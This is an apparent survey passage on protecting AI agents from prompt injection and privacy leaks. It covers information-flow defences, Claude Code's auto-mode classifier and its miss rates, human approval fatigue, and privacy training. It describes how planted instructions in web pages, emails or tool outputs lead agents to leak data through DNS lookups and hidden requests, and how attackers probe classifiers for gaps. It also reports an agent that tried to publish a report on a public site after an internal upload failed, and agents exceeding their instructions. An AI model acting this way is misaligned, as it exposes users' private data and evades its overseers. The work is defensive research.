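The PRUDENTIA agent extends FIDES by giving the planner the rules that apply to each tool and showing how restrictive the planner's own label currently is. The planner can then look for a plan that needs no approval. It must justify reading hidden data beforehand, because reading that data may block later actions.

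PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, meaning to declare it trustworthy. Suppose an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, the agent can complete the list after that one request instead of asking for approval ten times.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed an average of 19.2 interventions across all the tasks it completed, while FIDES needed 36.8. They completed similar shares of the tasks, 73.2% and 75.7% respectively. With o3-mini and no interventions allowed, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% and FIDES 50.1%, while an agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3%.

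Kolluri and colleagues also used WASP, a benchmark with simulated GitLab and Reddit sites. Attacks diverted the unprotected agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks in every comparison. But the users in WASP wanted only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to read what strangers had written.

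The claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo assumes that the person reviewing a blocked call recognises every attack. Endorsement makes a missed attack more serious, because a user who overlooks a hidden instruction in the email approves everything it leads to. Ten separate requests would give the user ten chances to notice the instruction, but would also be more likely to tire them.

Kolluri and colleagues decided against an equivalent shortcut for private data. Whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, so they prefer to ask the user about each call rather than declassify the data permanently. This fits contextual integrity well, but it means that endorsement saves the user no effort in deciding who may read something.

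### What the guarantees assume

Every guarantee here depends on correct labels and policies, which are hard to write for an agent. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, compare agents with phone apps, whose developers can list permissions in advance because an app does a fixed set of things. An agent's permissions depend on the request. To comment on one GitLab issue, it needs access only to that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary, the permissions should change, but by then the agent may have read hostile text, so it can't safely help choose them.

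FIDES and PRUDENTIA also depend on their tools' code being trustworthy, so a tool that secretly copied its input elsewhere would defeat them. SPA can at least protect its planner from misleading tool descriptions by having it plan with imaginary tools, which the system later matches to real ones. The matching failed so often that the agent completed only 6.7% of AgentDojo tasks with the label checks on.

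A legitimate tool can still do more than the person who approved it realised. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could run a common network-testing command without approval. The command's DNS lookup could leak a secret, as in the SalesBleed attack. Requiring approval for that command, as Claude Code did for many others, would have exposed the attempt.

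Rules also depend on tool calls that show what an action does. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that many browser agents work through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about a click can't easily specify who will see the result. The ceLLMate project applies its rules to the web requests that the clicks produce, using information from the site's developers.

Finally, the permitted-flow rule depends on an accurate list of observers. Software can usually look up the recipients of an email or the members of a group chat, which are the examples Costa and colleagues give, but a calendar's audience is harder to determine. FLOWSEAL takes the destination from the tool call, which may not identify everyone who can open the calendar. SPA sets one confidentiality limit for each tool, so the limit, like the Model Context Protocol's hints, can't differ between a private calendar and a shared one.

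Background software is even easier to overlook. For example, a permitted-flow check would have approved the files Copilot saved if the check's list had left out the Microsoft process that followed the links in those files.

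## Checking a write with a classifier or the user

Fixed rules can't cover every write. If a developer asks a coding agent to share a report with the team, there may be no rule that determines whether the developer would want it on a particular server. Current products ask the user for approval or leave the judgement to a classifier, a model that sorts proposed actions into safe and unsafe.

### Which actions reach Claude Code's classifier

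Claude Code originally asked users before it ran commands or changed files. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier makes most of these decisions. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

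Most actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic sorts them into three tiers:

1. Claude Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and anything the user's own rules permit.
2. It allows changes to files inside the project folder, which developers can review later through version control.
3. It sends everything else to the classifier, including terminal commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

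Very broad user rules could undermine this arrangement, so auto mode ignores any that would let the agent run arbitrary code. The classifier also has default rules. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reproduces one that allows read-only requests only if the address contains no sensitive information.

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It doesn't receive tool results either, which keeps any attacker's text in them from reaching it. A separate probe scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

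When the results are hidden, the classifier can't distinguish a detail the agent looked up from one it made up. If the agent checks whether a repository is public, the classifier's input includes the check but not the answer.

Each check has up to two stages. In the first, the classifier gives only a yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, it processes the same material again and writes out its reasoning before deciding. The agent receives the reason for a block and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

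### How the settings define "external"

To recognise a leak, the classifier needs a list of destinations that belong to the user's organisation. By default, the list includes only the working folder and the online repositories already linked to the project. An administrator can add the company's other repositories, cloud storage, internal domains and services. Anthropic treats a write to any destination not on the list as a possible leak. Gist services and public text-sharing sites aren't on the list unless someone adds them, so auto mode should block an agent from posting a debugging script there.

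The entries are ordinary sentences, written as if for a new engineer, and the classifier interprets them. They can limit what a trusted destination receives, so a private repository may receive confidential material but not passwords or personal data. The company can also describe where it keeps sensitive data and which audiences may receive it. That entry resembles a reader set, but the classifier has to interpret it, whereas FIDES or APPA would compare exact labels.

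Without such an entry, the list mainly guards against data leaving the company. If an agent copies a salary file to a server open to all staff, the data stays inside the company, so the classifier would have to recognise the problem from the file's name or the user's messages.

The classifier could also mistake a public repository for a private one. In August, Anthropic added a check for whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. But according to the settings page, the classifier treats a repository as private unless the host and name suggest otherwise or it has read other evidence to the contrary.

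Auto mode ignores any classifier settings stored in the project itself, because a downloaded repository could otherwise include its own exceptions. Developers can't delete the company's entries, but they can add exceptions that override some of its blocks. The built-in rule against leaking data is stricter, and the classifier should enforce it even if the user asks for the action. A company can accidentally remove this rule by writing its own list of strict rules without the setting that keeps the defaults. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that applies before the classifier.

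### What the error rates mean over 1,000 actions

Anthropic published separate error rates for three kinds of action when it described how auto mode works.

| Kind of action | Sample | Error rate | Errors in 1,000 such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees | 0.4% wrongly blocked | 4 harmless actions blocked |
| Overreaching | 52 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions | 17% missed | 170 overreaching actions allowed |
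| Synthetic leak attempts | 1,000 generated examples, many of them disguised | 5.7% missed | 57 leaks allowed |

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and 10 of them overreach. At these rates, the classifier would block about four of the 990 harmless actions and miss about two of the 10 overreaching ones. After a wrong block, the agent usually only has to retry, whereas a missed action might publish a customer's data.

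The 17% miss rate is the least certain figure. It represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A vague request to share something could cause the same error.

Anthropic could have been stricter by using the first stage alone, which would miss only 18 of 1,000 synthetic leaks. But it would also block 85 of 1,000 ordinary actions, so people would probably turn it off.

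Results are much worse when the user's instructions are unclear. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because changes to project files skip the classifier. The tasks were designed as a stress test, so the figure doesn't predict everyday performance, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier.

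### Attackers and the classifier

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures from outside testers. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier now caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo built the attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate for normal use.

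A second company, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because even without auto mode only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or about one in 1,100.

If an agent ignores a planted instruction, the attack fails even when the defence would have allowed it. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests the defence separately from the agent, by presenting the defence with tool calls that a task doesn't need, whether or not an agent would ever propose them. Sharma and colleagues tested five defences this way, including auto mode. How much the defences allowed depended on the model making the decisions, and the results also changed when they asked the same questions again.

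A classifier's mistakes are a particular problem because an attacker can search for them. Anyone can run Claude Code, try attacks until one works, and then use it against other people who have the same classifier. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes an attack that got past auto mode, which Johann Rehberger reported soon after the mode became the default. Willison had wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and prefers a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections that don't depend on a model's judgement.

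Auto mode can still stop leaks that involve no attacker. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. The coding agents in PixelLeak worked around an obstacle in a similar way.

### Trimming private data from a tool call

Blocking is a poor solution when the user wants the tool call and only some of its contents are private. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) describe a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist. The agent sends the weather service the name and address of a cancer centre, although the service needs only the city. ToolMinimize, which sits between the agent and its tools, changes the location to "New York, NY" and lets the call go ahead.

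It uses text patterns and a list of sensitive places to find private data, then checks the tool's description to determine what the tool needs. It can delete a detail, make it less specific, replace it with a harmless value or shorten it. For instance, it can change a calendar event called "Couples Counseling" to a plain appointment.

Li and Xu measure the benefit with a privacy cost. For each private item, they multiply three numbers and add up the results:

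cost = sum of (sensitivity × exposure × necessity)

Sensitivity runs from 1 to 4. Exposure runs from 0.2 for a tool on the user's own device to 1 for an outside company without a data agreement. The last number is 1 if the tool doesn't need the item and 0 if it does. In the weather example, the cancer centre's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score 3 each. The original call therefore scores 10 in total, and the rewritten one scores 0.

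Li and Xu first gave 20 everyday tasks to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, all now old models. Between 81% and 88% of the tool calls contained unnecessary private data. Explicit privacy instructions lowered this to 36% for GPT-4o but only to 76% for Llama. In a larger test with 307 calls, ToolMinimize cut the privacy cost by 81% to 92%, depending on the model, and every rewritten call remained valid.

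Removing private data can leave a tool call valid but no longer useful. When Li and Xu ran 20 tasks against simulated services, 16 gave equivalent results. The other four involved directions and needed the addresses that ToolMinimize had removed. ToolMinimize also flagged private data in 4 of 20 harmless examples and changed two of them.

The reported reductions count only the private data that ToolMinimize detected, and anything it misses goes out unchanged. Its basic version found 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding a language-processing tool raised this to 73.9%.

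The basic version also leaves the body of an email unchanged, since an email tool needs one. In an optional step, a language model judges whether each private detail in the text is necessary. This step raised the savings to between 85% and 96% but added about 0.8 seconds to each call. The basic check usually takes under 2 milliseconds.

Exposure depends on who runs the tool, so the same event counts as equally exposed in a private calendar and a shared one. A vague title is safer in both, but less useful when the user is the only reader. ToolMinimize isn't designed to stop prompt injection, so it complements a check on where the data is going.

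### How well people catch dangerous actions

Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, and its August figure was 97%. Most requests are for harmless commands, so a high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they pay more attention when asked about the work as a whole.

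Anthropic also ran a direct test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, a research company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Fatigue explains part of the difference. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its classifier does better.

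Independent evidence also suggests that people are a weak check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, some to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, a request had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action still allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. In a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user. It correctly referred all seven overreaching actions, but users allowed 46% of them.

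A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, with a choice of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, including 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. This group saw fewer requests than the first, so reducing interruptions, as PRUDENTIA's planning does, may not be enough to make people more careful.

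Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. The overreaching action people approved most often was calling the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers might welcome. Only 21% of the people who reviewed every action let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling.

People had trouble spotting privacy leaks even before agents were common. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (2024), Zhang, Guo and Li had 300 people write a message and then compare it with an agent's draft. The drafts came from models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and all contained sensitive details. One draft, a Slack update for colleagues, revealed the user's financial difficulties.

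Participants chose before anyone mentioned privacy. Almost half preferred the agent's draft or liked both equally. Participants' own messages had disclosed an average of 15.7% of the details that they later rated as harmful to share. That rose to 55.0% with the drafts they accepted, or 38.4% if a tie counts as a rejection. Only 28.3% noticed the leak and rejected the draft because of it. Many of the others judged the drafts by qualities such as tone. Today's models may write more careful drafts, but these results show how easily a reader can approve a well-written message that discloses too much.

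### What a confirmation must show

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that an approval button only appears to provide supervision if users can't see what the agent is doing or change its course. A request to create an event on Thursday, for example, gives the manager almost no information about the risk. To judge it, the manager needs to see the text about Dana's redundancy, the name of the team calendar and the fact that everyone at the company can read it. The usefulness of confirmations such as Google's for Gemini's events and OpenAI's Safe Url depends on the details they show.

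The history of the data can matter as much as its contents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants to send an auditor only the totals from a set of invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. The user can recognise the leak only by learning how the agent made the file.

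Hossain and colleagues had 80 people judge requests like this, half of them unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
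| The same facts, with the relevant history linked to the result | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last version repeated the user's restriction word for word, showed the exact action and gave a short summary of its overall effect. In the invoice example, the summary was that the agent had built the attachment from full invoice rows and was about to send it to the auditor. The user could check the summary by opening the records behind it.

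Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Linking the history may have helped further, but each group had only 20 people, so the difference could be due to chance. Linking didn't help when the leak depended on several earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two fullest prompts. They also took about twice as long to answer the better prompts as the short description, which would be hard to sustain over hundreds of requests a day.

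The information used to check a write must come from a more reliable source than the agent's own account, since an agent that has misjudged its audience will also describe that audience wrongly. Hossain and colleagues use separate software that records each tool call and tracks which files the agent used to create other files. When this software blocked calls without human involvement, it reduced the unsafe actions carried out by a small Llama model from 52 to 6 in 120 runs. The agent completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104.

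This worked much less well when some records were missing, because the software blocked so many uncertain calls that only 76.7% of legitimate tasks succeeded. Hossain and colleagues suggest passing uncertain cases to the user and stating exactly what is unknown. With a shared calendar, the missing fact may be who can open it, and the user may not know that either.

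## Teaching a model to work out who will see its output

Classifiers and confirmation prompts check a write after the agent has composed it. They would have less to catch if the agent correctly worked out who would see the write. Ways to improve its judgement range from written instructions, which take the least effort, to retraining, which takes the most.

### Written policies

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested how well a written policy protects a secret. Their agent, running on GPT-4o, held a made-up access token that it was allowed to send to only one trusted server. It read web pages designed to make it send the token elsewhere. The policy's wording strongly affected how well the token was protected.

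| Policy given to the agent | Attempts that leaked the token |
|---|---|
| No confidentiality policy | 38.1% |
| General instruction not to disclose the token | 31.9% |
| List of specific forbidden behaviours | 48.8% |
| The same list, forbidding disclosure "in any form" | 0% |

The general instruction made little difference. Attempts under it succeeded 31.9% of the time in one run and 40.0% in another, so the list alone may not have been much worse. But the list clearly didn't solve the problem, whereas the broad clause stopped all 120 attempts.

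This suggests a policy shouldn't rely on its author to predict every way data might leave. Rahman and Kim still consider the broad clause the least dependable of the defences that worked, because it depends on the model recognising each new case as covered. They couldn't test this properly, since the new attacks they tried failed even under the general instruction. They prefer to restrict where the agent can send data.

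The token was also unusually easy to protect because the task never required it. The manager's agent can't withhold Dana's redundancy terms from everyone, since the personnel department needs them. A policy for such data has to specify who may receive it, and to follow that policy the agent has to know who will see its output.

Instructions to respect privacy have had mixed results on more ordinary material. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 invented scenarios, chosen because models tended to leak in them. A privacy instruction reduced GPT-5.5's leak rate from 23.3% to 14.5% without making it omit more of what the task needed. Claude Opus 4.7's leak rate also fell, from 34.1% to 22.8%, but its omission rate rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. The instruction had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model.

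Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes a less encouraging study, in which models told to protect privacy tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40. It reached 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompt five times, so one good answer is weak evidence that a policy works.

### Listing who receives what

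A model may be able to identify private information and still disclose it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy in Action* that GPT-4o correctly identified sensitive information 98% of the time when asked, yet leaked some of it in 33.1% of tasks. Its written reasoning rarely mentioned privacy and was mostly about finishing the task.

Their remedy, PrivacyChecker, is a set of instructions that makes the model consider privacy before it acts:

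1. The model lists each flow of information that the task might involve. For each flow, it gives the sender, recipient, subject, type of information and conditions of transfer, which are the five values used in contextual integrity.
2. It decides whether each flow is appropriate, answering yes or no with a short reason.
3. It writes the message, and removes or generalises anything it marked "no".

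The model should list everyone who can open the team calendar as a recipient of the note about Dana, which makes it obvious that it shouldn't approve the note. If it lists only the manager, it will approve the note by the same reasoning.

Wang and colleagues tested PrivacyChecker on 493 tasks from PrivacyLens, an existing set of privacy tests. The comparison agents already had a general privacy instruction. Helpfulness is a score from 0 to 3.

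| Model | Leak rate before | Leak rate after | Helpfulness before | Helpfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.1% | 8.3% | 2.69 | 2.45 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.1% | 7.3% | 2.58 | 2.35 |
| o1 | 27.2% | 11.6% | 2.69 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3-8B, without reasoning | 39.8% | 24.2% | 2.68 | 2.65 |

When the researchers supplied the correct list of flows, GPT-4o's leak rate fell further, to 4.3%, so errors in the list seem to have caused about half of the leaks that had remained. When the model did not write out its judgements, Qwen3-14B's leak rate nearly doubled, from 15.9% to 30.6%.

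DeepSeek-R1 failed in other ways. In 18 of its 36 remaining failures, it listed the flow correctly but misjudged it. In another 11, it judged the flow correctly and then leaked the information anyway. Software that enforced the model's own judgements might have prevented those 11.

PrivacyChecker was less effective in tasks with more tools. In live tests with OpenAI's o3, it reduced the leak rate from 24.3% to 6.7% when two agents exchanged messages using Gmail and Notion. In 36 new tasks that added Google Calendar, Slack or Messenger, it reduced the rate only from 28.6% to 16.7%. The model often missed information flows or described them ambiguously, which is a concern for office agents that write to many places.

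A later test suggests that PrivacyChecker reduces usefulness more than the helpfulness scores imply. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) studied agents that serve a whole team and counted how many of the necessary facts the agents gathered for each decision. PrivacyChecker reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's inappropriate disclosures from 24.8% to about 6%, but the share of necessary facts it gathered fell from 97.0% to 77.9%.

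In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had difficulty withholding private details attached to something useful, such as the medical appointment that explains why an employee is busy from ten to eleven. It disclosed 35.7% of these details, but only 0.2% of personal details that had nothing to do with the task.

### Guidance from a second model

PrivacyChecker gives every task the same instructions. In *Contextualized Privacy Defense for LLM Agents*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead use a second model, the instructor. It reads what a tool has just returned, such as a new email, and gives the agent advice for that situation before the agent acts.

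Suppose an assistant's agent holds a manager's meeting time and ID number, and a subordinate asks for both. A classifier that checks the reply can only block the whole reply, while the instructor can instruct the agent to give the meeting time and withhold the ID number.

Wen and colleagues simulated such conversations among three agents: one for the person the data is about, one that holds the data, and one that tries to obtain it. They used 15 scenarios for training and another 100 for testing. Each scenario had one to three items that the agent holding the data should share and one to three that it should protect.

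The instructor, a small Qwen3-4B model, was trained on 185 conversations in which attackers had obtained protected data. Each conversation was cut off before the advice that had failed to prevent the leak. The instructor wrote new advice, the agent took one more action, and the instructor received a reward based on the result. This is reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards.

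The reward took account of both privacy and usefulness:

reward = 2a / (a + b + A)

Here A is the number of items the agent should share, a is how many of those it shared, and b is how many protected items it leaked. If there are two items to share, sharing both and leaking nothing earns 1. Sharing both but leaking one protected item earns 0.8, and saying nothing earns 0.

The instructor didn't learn well from the combined reward at first, so Wen and colleagues rewarded only privacy for the first 400 training steps and used the combined reward for the last 200. When they rewarded only privacy throughout, the instructor protected 97.4% of the private items in the test scenarios, but the agent shared only 48.0% of what it should have.

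The experiment compared the instructor against three alternatives: no defence, an automatically improved privacy prompt, and a trained guard model that could block messages. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. The last column gives results on the training scenarios against attackers who had searched for ways to get past the defences.

| Defence | Protected items kept private | Shareable items shared | Kept private under tuned attacks |
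|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 80.7% | 8.8% |
| Improved prompt | 85.1% | 82.7% | 55.1% |
| Trained guard | 83.6% | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Trained instructor | 94.2% | 80.6% | 79.5% |

The instructor cut the leak rate for protected items from 63.2% to 5.8% with almost no loss of helpfulness. But the improved prompt needed no model training and came close in the ordinary tests, scoring 83.8% on the combined measure against the instructor's 86.5%. With only five training scenarios, the prompt did slightly better. The instructor's main advantage was against determined attackers, though they still obtained about a fifth of the protected items.

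Before training, the guard sometimes wrongly concluded that the agent could pass on a private detail because the data's owner had sent it to the agent without being blocked. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, found a similar confusion when one message involved several flows of information. In up to 65% of cases, agents treated permission for one flow as permission for another. A model learning to judge audiences has to learn that an agent may be allowed to read something but not to share it.

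### Training the model itself

Reinforcement learning can also train the agent's own model, so that it needs no adviser. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) first instructed models to consider whether sharing each personal detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate, then trained models to do this better. Microsoft researchers worked on both this method and PrivacyChecker, and Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* presents the two as complementary.

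The dissertation *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which includes this work, describes the dataset. GPT-4 generated 729 examples, of which 590 were for training. Each contains a task, such as sending an email, along with information the task requires and information the model should withhold, mixed together without labels.

The reward is the share of required keywords in the model's answer minus the share of restricted keywords. An answer with three of four required keywords and one of two restricted ones earns 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An answer in the wrong format earns −1.

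After training, Qwen2.5-7B left out all the restricted information in 75.0% of the test examples, up from 46.9%. It also included everything required in 67.2%, up from 62.5%, but it did both in only 48.4%.

The researchers also ran the trained models on PrivacyLens, whose tasks are longer and involve more tools. The table gives leak rates among helpful answers only, so a model can't lower its rate by refusing to help.

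| Model | Untrained | With the reasoning prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 46.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4% | 45.7% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.2% | 44.4% | 34.4% |

Training had little effect on helpfulness. The larger Qwen model's score fell from 2.37 to 2.30 out of 3, and the smaller one's rose from 1.99 to 2.08. Mistral's score dropped from 1.78 to 1.17 with the reasoning prompt alone, but was 1.84 after training.

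The keyword reward is easy to inspect but crude. A model can reveal a secret in different words without penalty, and it gets no credit for paraphrasing a fact the task requires. When Tamber and colleagues trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, with this reward, its leak rate on their scenarios fell from 74.6% to 42.9%. But the share of answers that left out necessary information rose from 41.2% to 54.2%, so some of the improvement came from saying less.

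Tamber and colleagues replaced the keywords with human judgements. They had 599 people compare pairs of agent responses, mark leaks and omissions, and explain their choices. During training, a judge model used these comments to score new responses to the same scenario. After training, Qwen3-8B leaked in 41.2% of cases and omitted something in 48.8%. It avoided both errors in 28.1% of cases, compared with 25.7% under the keyword reward and 13.3% before training.

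That gain is modest. GPT-5.5 avoided both errors in 63.2% of cases without this training, so a company that can choose its model will probably benefit more from picking a stronger one than from training a small one. The human judgements were also uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed on whether a response leaked private information only 78.4% of the time.

The training may not carry over to shared office agents. Gupta and colleagues tested a 4-billion-parameter model that Tamber and colleagues had trained on human judgements, and it disclosed 76.2% of the inappropriate information. GPT-5.6 Sol disclosed 24.8%, but it is a much stronger model, so the comparison doesn't show that the training was useless. Two researchers worked on both papers, so bias against the method is unlikely.

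### Learning an organisation's norms

The people who judged those responses could say what most people consider private, but they couldn't know whether a particular company lets all its staff see a delayed launch date. The company's old permission decisions, or the corrections employees make to an agent's drafts, may provide evidence of its norms.

Very little published research uses such evidence, and no 2026 system appears to learn a whole organisation's sharing norms from past permissions or user corrections. The dissertation on reinforcement learning leaves this customisation to future work, and suggests changing the lists of required and restricted information or extracting rules from company policies. PrivacyChecker accepts a written guideline, which a company could adapt, but a general guideline reduced GPT-4o's leak rate only from 8.3% to 7.3% and didn't help Qwen3-14B.

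The closest work predicts the choices of individuals. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which data an agent could share with tools in various situations. Their system predicts a person's answers from that person's earlier ones and from the answers of similar people. Its accuracy was 85.1% overall and 94.4% on high-confidence predictions. With no history from the person, accuracy was 66.9%, and adding their decisions on one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8%.

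A company could try the same approach with its employees' decisions, but a model that predicts those decisions accurately can also repeat the employees' mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that participants often granted too much or too little access. A system trained on the approvals in Yan's study would learn to allow many actions that went beyond the task.

Old sharing settings are even weaker evidence of what an employee wants. A folder may be open to the whole company because somebody chose that or because nobody changed the default. Corrections are better evidence, but employees correct only the leaks they notice.

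Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that agents with no record of what the user normally allowed were more likely to accept requests beyond their authority. They also warn that an attacker who influences early interactions could teach the agent false norms and exploit them later.

### Settings and processes the model never sees

A model can learn that a subordinate shouldn't receive a manager's ID number, but it can't learn from other people's conversations whether a particular subordinate can open a particular manager's calendar. Even if it learned that office calendars are often shared and became more cautious, it would still be guessing who can see a given calendar.

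*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) measured what agents do when a decisive fact is missing. In one example, a user asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent shares the whole folder, including a "Team Reference Sheet" that only managers and the personnel department may read. Neither the sheet's title nor the tool's response mentions this restriction.

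Wu and Gong gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 60 tasks of this kind. Each model broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of them. These rates don't predict everyday performance, because they deliberately hid the necessary facts and used a prompt that encouraged the agents to carry out requests. But the results show that strong models can't reliably make up for missing information by reasoning.

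Wu and Gong also built a checker with access to a record of the company's documents, contacts and permissions. Before each action, it works out what the action would change and tests the result against seven rules. It judged 93.0% of cases correctly, compared with 68.8% for a checker that looked only at content. In the test, the record was complete and accurate, but a real company would rarely have such a record.

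In the onboarding example, the agent knew who would receive the file but not who was allowed to read it. In the team calendar example, the agent may know that Dana's terms are confidential but not who can open the calendar. Training an agent to work out one of these things doesn't teach it to work out the other.

Background processes are harder still. PrivacyChecker prompts the model to identify the intended recipient of each information flow. When Copilot saved a file for a user, the user was the intended recipient. The Microsoft process that followed the file's links wasn't meant to receive anything, so the model could answer every question in the checklist correctly and still approve the file.

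Better tools would help more here than further training. If a calendar tool returned the list of people who can open the calendar, a trained model could apply what it has learned about them. When a tool can't provide that list, the agent could ask the user or assume that anyone might read the result, much as Liu's memory system recalls only public facts when it can't identify who is present.

The training methods described here give the agent little reason to check who else could read its output. Their rewards depend on which items the agent discloses in scenarios where the recipient is already known, so the agent isn't rewarded for checking.

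## Testing whether data reaches the wrong observer

The easiest place to look for leaks is the agent's reply to the user, but most of the documented leaks left by another route. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured how much a tester would miss by reading only the reply.

### Leaks that the reply doesn't show

The researchers ran the whole experiment on their own machines. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One server supplied web pages containing hidden instructions, and another acted as the attacker's server and recorded every request it received. The user always asked for a summary of a page.

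A request reached the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88.1%, though the paper's summary puts the probability at about 0.89. In 95% of these cases, the agent's reply looked harmless. For 100 attacked runs, that works out as follows:

- about 12 send nothing to the attacker;
- about 84 contact the attacker's server and end with a harmless reply;
- about 4 contact the server and show some sign of it in the reply.

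A tester who read only the replies would therefore report a leak rate of about 4% instead of 88%.

These figures count requests, and not every request carried private data. In half the runs, the attacker asked for everything at once, and the first request contained private data 96.7% of the time. In the other half, the instructions spread the data over several requests, which made each one look less suspicious but made the attack less reliable.

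Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker. The private data was already in the model's context, and the model had almost no instructions about security. The 0.89 figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a commercial product would leak. The gap between the reply and the server's log is more likely to hold elsewhere, because an agent can write a good summary whether or not it has also contacted an outside server. The agent never contacted that server in 120 runs with harmless pages, so a request in the log was also a reliable sign of an attack.

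The researchers then tried several defences, with 30 runs for each. With stronger security instructions, requests still got through in 66.7% of runs. With a list of approved sites, the agent tried to contact the attacker in every run, but no request arrived. A tester needs to count both the tool calls and the requests that reach the attacker's server, because the model was still fooled even though the software around it stopped the requests. The attacker's address was clearly outside the list, so this didn't test the kind of shared or relaying site that let data out of Claude Cowork and Copilot.

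### Words, tool calls and an outsider's view

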